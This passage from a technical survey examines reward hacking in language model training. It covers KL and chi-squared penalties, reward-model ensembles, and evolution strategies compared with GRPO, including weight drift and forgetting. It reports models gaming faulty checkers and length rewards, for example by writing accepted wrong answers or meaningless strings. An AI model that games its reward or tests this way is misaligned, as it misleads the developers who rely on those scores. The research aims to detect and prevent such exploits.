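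Kwa and colleagues prove a limit on what KL penalties can do. If the original policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. That policy can do this without having any more true value than the original.

The construction is a policy that very occasionally gives an extreme answer. Suppose that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. A policy that gives answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves normally, raises the average proxy score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. However large λ is, the penalty becomes negligible if the extreme answers are rare and extreme enough.

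The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. If instead the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two public reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails.

They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores from one of these models, Starling 7B. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it one time in a hundred would diverge from the language model by 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The construction would therefore achieve little with this reward model, although it might achieve more with a different search or a future reward model. Capping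 the score, as the ST5 group did with antenna gain, would rule out an unlimited increase.

### Correlated proxies

A different measure of distance closes the loophole in the KL penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the original policy. They call it reward hacking if optimising the proxy gives a policy with less true reward than the original. Their remedy is to maximise

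average proxy score − σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the original policy. For single answers, χ² is Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1. For a policy that takes many actions, the calculation uses how often it takes each action in each situation.

Squaring the new probability heavily penalises favouring very rare answers. For the two heavy-tailed policies described above, √χ² is about 300 and 10,000, so this penalty rises where the KL penalty fell almost to zero.

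The correlation also gives a guarantee. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the original policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If P is the new policy's average proxy score, the remainder can average no lower than −√(χ² − P²), so the true reward improves by at least

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

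For a policy with P = 1 and χ² = 2, this bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.46 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.4, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.52.

Liu and colleagues train the policy to maximise this worst case directly. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic management, diabetes treatment, the tomato-watering world and language model training. It had better worst-case results than the earlier method and a competitive true reward. The worst-case comparison favours their method because that score is what it optimises. A fairer test on the traffic and pandemic tasks averaged the reward over 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Their policies generally had higher averages and varied less.

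The method's main weakness is that r is unknown when the true reward is unavailable. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best calculated worst case, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. The guarantee also fails for actions that the original policy never takes, because the correlation contains no information about them. Some trained policies took such actions, so Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how often the actions occurred. Better estimates of how far the policy had moved from the original reduced the problem, even for the earlier method.

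### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also combine several reward models, as with the protein predictors, by taking their average or lowest score or by penalising disagreement between them. Aouad and colleagues cite these ensembles as a way to reduce overoptimisation. According to the title of one paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

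In the language model test by Liu and colleagues, training against an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the original policy and gave a lower worst-case score than their own method. They tested only one task, with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the true reward, so a better ensemble might do more.

Ensembles fail when their members share an error, as the protein and drug predictors did. Wahi warns that the language model judges on a panel may all favour long answers or familiar phrases. Repeated optimisation against the same panel tends to find such shared errors. Wahi recommends checking whether an exploit that works on one judge also works on the others, and measuring task quality separately, since agreement among the judges is not evidence that they are right.

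## Model weights tuned by evolution strategies

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model's weights by calculating how each weight affects the probability of an answer. An evolution strategy is a black-box search because it changes the weights using only the scores of altered copies of the model. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this works on language models with billions of weights. The paper also claims that the method is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, but the evidence is one small experiment. Later studies disagree about whether the method damages abilities that the score does not measure.

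### The algorithm

Each update has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise to every weight of each copy. The noise is σε, where σ sets its size and ε is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each weight.
2. Have every copy answer the training prompts, and score the answers.
3. Standardise the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
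4. Multiply each copy's ε by its standardised score, average the results over the copies, and move the original weights in that direction.

Writing θ for the weights, zᵢ for the standardised score of copy i and α for the step size, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ zᵢ εᵢ

Suppose a model has one weight, and three copies have ε equal to 1, −0.5 and −0.8 and scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The standardised scores zᵢ are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The average of zᵢεᵢ is 0.73, so the weight rises by 0.73α. The best copy, whose weight was raised, contributes to this increase, and so does the worst copy, because its ε and standardised score are both negative.

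On their main arithmetic task, Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. Earlier work had used 10,000 copies or more for networks of a few million weights. Each copy always writes its most probable next token, so any difference in score comes from the weights, not from random sampling. The program needs no gradients, which saves a lot of memory, and it can store the random seed instead of the noise itself.

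### Why the update climbs a smoothed score

The update does not aim for the model with the highest score. It aims for a model whose altered copies score well on average.

Let F(θ) be the score of a model with weights θ. The smoothed score is the average under noise of scale σ:

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

With u = θ + σε for the weights of a copy, this is the integral

F_σ(θ) = ∫ F(u) · p(u − θ) du

where p is the density of the noise, which is proportional to exp(−|u − θ|²/(2σ²)). The weights θ now appear only in p, so only p has to be differentiated. Its derivative with respect to θ is p multiplied by (u − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The slope of the smoothed score is therefore

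∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε]

Averaging score times noise over random copies and dividing by σ gives an unbiased estimate of this slope, as Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. The derivation doesn't require differentiating F, so the score can be just pass or fail. Subtracting the mean score only multiplies the expected step by (N − 1)/N, because the noise has mean zero. Dividing by the scores' standard deviation mostly changes the step's length.

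If a model scores 1 but all its altered copies score 0, its smoothed score is 0. If another model and all its copies score 0.8, its smoothed score is 0.8, so the search favors it over the first. The ST5 group did something similar by randomly bending the wires of its simulated antennas. Jakobi's noisy simulators varied the robot's surroundings, whereas an evolution strategy varies the design itself.

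### GRPO, the method for comparison

The reinforcement learning method in these comparisons is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, it samples a group of answers from one model, scores them and standardises the scores within the group. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their standardised scores are 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. GRPO then uses gradients to make every token of above-average answers more likely and every token of below-average answers less likely, while discouraging large changes in a single step.

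GRPO readily exploits a faulty scorer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Acceptance rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The same thing happened in all five runs, each of which sampled only 320 answers. However, the exploit was already common before GRPO began, when more than half of the accepted answers were wrong.

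A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, can help prevent exploits. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO drifted towards very short answers, some with no reasoning, when the penalty was small. But in one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), strengthening the penalty cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent, because it also limited changes that would have improved the model. A method that avoided exploits without a KL penalty would therefore be useful.

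### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues tested for reward hacking by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The score was

−|length of the answer − length of the reference answer|

measured in characters. Training used two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The reference answers were "8" and "No". The score ignores what an answer says, so any two characters would have earned full marks on the second prompt.

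They trained models with both methods for 1,000 updates, four times at each setting, and tested them on eight other simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. They rescaled the score so that an answer of exactly the reference length gets 1 and an answer 2,000 characters away from it gets 0. The table lists the settings that averaged above 0.85, with standard deviations across runs.

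| Method and setting | Score | KL divergence from the original (nats) | Nonsense in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | no |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | no |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | no |
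| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | no |

With no penalty or a penalty of 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did, although it had no penalty and received no information about how far the model had moved. Its results also varied much less from run to run.

The experiment covers one model and one very simple proxy, with four runs per setting. At 95 per cent confidence, four clean runs rule out only failure rates above 53 per cent. Pooling the runs at all three noise levels that Qiu and colleagues tried gives 12 clean runs, which are still compatible with a failure rate of 22 per cent. A slightly larger penalty also stopped GRPO from producing nonsense.

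Qiu and colleagues say that the evolution strategy avoided nonsense despite scoring about as well as GRPO at the two lowest penalties. But the averages in those two rows leave out the runs that produced nonsense, so they do not show how high the exploit scored. On the rescaled measure, a meaningless string of the right length would score 1, while 0.919 means that the answers were still about 160 characters from the reference length on average. The evolution strategy ended well short of 1, and the experiment does not show what it would do if it optimised the score further.

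Nonsense is also the easiest failure to notice. A fluent wrong answer, such as "Lyons" for the capital of France, gets the same score as "Paris". The main comparison reports scores and KL divergence instead of the share of correct answers. Qiu and colleagues say that low KL divergence goes with good question-answering, so a low value is indirect evidence that the answers stayed sensible.

The result may depend on how well GRPO is set up. Qiu and colleagues found that the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all seven models they tested on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution strategy code with a different GRPO set-up and found that GRPO won on seven of eight combinations of model and task. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B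 on Countdown, the first group reports accuracy of 37.3 per cent for the evolution strategy and at most 31.0 per cent for GRPO and its variants, while the second reports 53.0 per cent for the evolution strategy and 56.4 per cent for GRPO. If accuracy differs this much between laboratories, the rate of reward hacking could differ too.

### Which exploits smoothing removes

Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons for their result. First, GRPO makes a random choice at every token, which gives it many chances to hit on a single symbol that raises the score. Second, an evolution strategy optimises a whole neighbourhood of models, and an exploit usually does not have high-scoring neighbours. They also hypothesise, relatedly, that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged score, but they say this still lacks direct evidence.

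The second reason can be checked with a calculation. Suppose that an exploit adds a bump to the score with the shape of a Gaussian curve. At a distance x from its centre, the bump has height exp(−|x|²/(2w²)), where w is its width. Averaging over noise of scale σ multiplies the height of the peak by √(w²/(w² + σ²)) for each direction in which the exploit is sensitive to the weights. With D such directions, the fraction that remains is

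(w²/(w² + σ²))^(D/2)

| Width of the exploit | Height left, D = 10 | Height left, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 10⁻¹⁰ | practically 0 |
| σ | 0.03 | practically 0 |
| 10σ | 0.95 | 0.007 |
| 100σ | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

Smoothing removes narrow exploits and leaves broad ones. If D directions in weight space affect an exploit, the noise along them has a typical length of σ√D, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each direction. The exploit survives only if it is wide compared with that length. D can be far smaller than the number of weights, because many directions may not affect the exploit.

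Nobody has measured D or w for a real exploit in a language model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that 30 copies may be enough because fine-tuning depends on relatively few directions. If it does, the protection against exploits is also weaker. For example, an exploit with D = 2 and w = σ keeps half its height.

The formula also applies to good solutions. Suppose D is 10 and a good solution adds 1 to the score and has a width of 3σ. It keeps 59 per cent of its height. An exploit that adds 20 but has a width of 0.1σ almost vanishes, so the search settles on the good solution. An exploit that adds 3 and is as wide as the good solution also keeps 59 per cent of its height, so the search settles on the exploit.

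Ba and colleagues warn that a small noise scale σ can let the search overfit the scores it receives, while a large one can make training collapse. Averaging over the noise flattens a narrow exploit less when σ is small. An exploit of width 0.001 in ten directions would keep 3 per cent of its height with σ = 0.001, but 33 per cent with σ = 0.0005.

An actual search estimates the smoothed score from a few copies, and standardising their scores limits how far a single copy can move the model. If one of 30 copies hits an exploit and the other 29 score the same, that copy's standardised score is √29, or 5.4, however much the exploit raises its raw score. With the step size at half of σ, the update moves the model about 9 per cent of the way towards that copy. If the exploit is narrow, the model is still outside it, and the next 30 copies will probably miss it. A broad exploit raises the scores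 of many copies, so the steps towards it add up.

GRPO also standardises scores, which limits the influence of an extreme score. But when a sampled answer contains a string of symbols that happens to score well, GRPO directly raises the probability of writing that string again. This fits the first reason that Qiu and colleagues give, but the conciseness experiment cannot separate it from the second.

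One could test the smoothing explanation by adding noise of scale σ to the weights of the GRPO models that produced nonsense. If the scores collapse, the exploit was narrow enough for smoothing to remove it. If the noisy copies still produce high-scoring nonsense, smoothing does not explain why the evolution strategy avoided the exploit.

There is some older evidence that the method finds solutions surrounded by other good solutions. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment on a network of nearly 167,000 weights, in which models produced by an evolution strategy tolerated changes to their weights better than models produced by a method that estimated the slope at a single point. The derivation predicts this tolerance, but it does not show that the models behave as the designer wanted.

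### Learned reward models

The exploits that most trouble developers often come from reward models fitted to human preferences, but none of these studies of evolution strategies tests such a model. Qiu and colleagues scored conciseness by counting characters, and the comparisons with GRPO on mathematics and reasoning scored answers for correctness.

The smoothing formula suggests that the conciseness result may not carry over. If a reward model overrates long answers or a confident tone, many settings of the weights will make the tuned model wordier or more confident, and small changes to those weights will not undo the effect. Such exploits are probably broad, so smoothing would leave them in place. An odd string of tokens that happens to get an extreme score is more likely to be a narrow exploit.

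A useful test would train one language model with both methods against the same reward model and judge the answers with a more trusted measure, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. It should compare the two at equal proxy scores, since otherwise an evolution strategy could look more resistant to exploits only because it had raised the proxy score less.

### How far the weights move

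An evolution strategy moves the weights much further than GRPO does. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading questions. They gave the evolution strategy 100 updates per task and ran GRPO without a KL penalty. They then measured the distance from the original weights as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

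Most of this distance comes from a random walk. Suppose that the noise in some weight has no effect on the score. Its updates then have a mean of zero, but they do not vanish. The squares of the N standardised scores add up to N, so the average of zᵢεᵢ has variance 1/N, and one update changes the weight by a random amount with variance α²/N. Over T updates of d such weights, the expected squared distance is

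α² · d · T / N

Hoy and colleagues used 30 copies and α = 0.00075. With d set at 4 billion, the formula can be compared with their measurements.

| After training on | Predicted distance | Measured distance | GRPO's distance | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 | 87 |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 | 107 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 | 91 |
| Reading questions | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 | 94 |

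The prediction matches to within 1 per cent even though it assumes that no weight affects the score, so only a tiny share of the movement must have improved the model. A test by Hoy and colleagues also supports this. When they moved the original model in the direction of the evolution strategy's changes, its performance on other tasks declined much as it did in a random direction. GRPO's direction did more damage per unit of distance, but GRPO moved the model only about a hundredth as far.

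The random walk may also explain why a model might lose abilities. After 100 updates, the typical change to a weight is α√(T/N), or 0.0014, which is about 0.9 times the σ that Hoy and colleagues used. After 400 updates it is 1.8σ. The search favours models that still do the trained task after noise of scale σ, so that task can withstand a drift of roughly this size, but the search does not select for the same robustness on other tasks.

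### Forgetting

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown examples, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO, and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy was close to its peak after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The evolution strategy moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did and changed most of them, whereas GRPO left about 95 per cent nearly untouched. Stopping the evolution strategy at 200 updates would have avoided part of the HellaSwag loss with almost no loss of Countdown accuracy.

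Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured forgetting on a single test. They tracked it for one model and one training task.

Hoy and colleagues had more mixed results. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and instruction following with IFEval.

| Test | Original model | After evolution strategy | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
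| IFEval | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

The MMLU score fell at every stage under the evolution strategy, while instruction-following improved. Longer training, with 300 updates per task, gave higher accuracy on each task alone but clearly damaged performance on earlier tasks when the tasks came in sequence.

These measurements also qualify the low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment, because a small divergence on questions like those in training is weak evidence that the rest of the model's behaviour is intact. After the first task, Hoy and colleagues also found a lower divergence with the evolution strategy on that task's own questions, at 0.21 nats compared with 0.38 for GRPO. But training on mathematics then shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats with the evolution strategy and 0.01 with GRPO. The average shift on tasks outside training was 53 per cent of the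 shift on the trained task with the evolution strategy and 23 per cent with GRPO, though the evolution strategy's figure varied widely over three runs.

Qiu and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that models tuned by evolution strategies are "less likely to lose ethical guardrails". They inferred this from the conciseness experiment and the earlier work on robustness. The forgetting studies did not measure safety behaviour either, but the fall in MMLU shows that an ability can deteriorate when the score being optimised doesn't include it.

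### Does large drift have to cause forgetting?

Ba and colleagues (August 2026) argue that it does not. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and a fourth on harder mathematics. The evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but this distance was still only about 2 to 4 per cent of the length of the original weight vector.

Most of that movement was unnecessary. When Ba and colleagues reset the weights that had changed least to their original values, accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had undone a very large share of the changes. This fits the random walk, in which most of the movement is unrelated to the score. Resetting weights this way may also reduce side effects, but only if the drift caused them.

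The next table gives the average change on five tasks outside training for the three models trained on GSM8K. The changes are in percentage points, calculated from results reported by Ba and colleagues. The first pair of columns covers accuracy with a single answer, and the second covers the share of questions with at least one right answer out of 32.

| Model | One answer, evolution strategy | One answer, GRPO | 32 answers, evolution strategy | 32 answers, GRPO |
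|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

These averages show no sign of broad forgetting. Ba and colleagues say that the evolution strategy preserved other abilities better than GRPO, but this is true only when the model gives 32 answers to each question. With one answer, which is what most users see, GRPO did better on all three models. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on fewer ways of answering, which makes the first answer more likely to be right but reduces the chance that any of 32 will be. Averages can hide losses on individual tasks. For example, the smallest model's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, fell from 27.6 to 24.9 per cent under the evolution strategy and to 25.0 per cent under GRPO.

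Ba and colleagues blame the forgetting in the earlier work on overfitting to small training sets. This is plausible, since both Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues trained on only 200 examples per task. But the main comparison by Ba and colleagues changed the training data, the models and the tests of other abilities at once, so it does not isolate the effect of training set size. An experiment that varied only the number of examples, with the same number of updates and HellaSwag as the test, would separate overfitting from drift, because the random walk covers the same distance whatever the size of the training set.

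The number of updates may matter as much as the data. Ba and colleagues trained on one data set at a time, whereas Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in a row and found that the drop in MMLU performance built up across them. Ba and colleagues warn that evolution strategies may preserve abilities inconsistently when developers update a model repeatedly.
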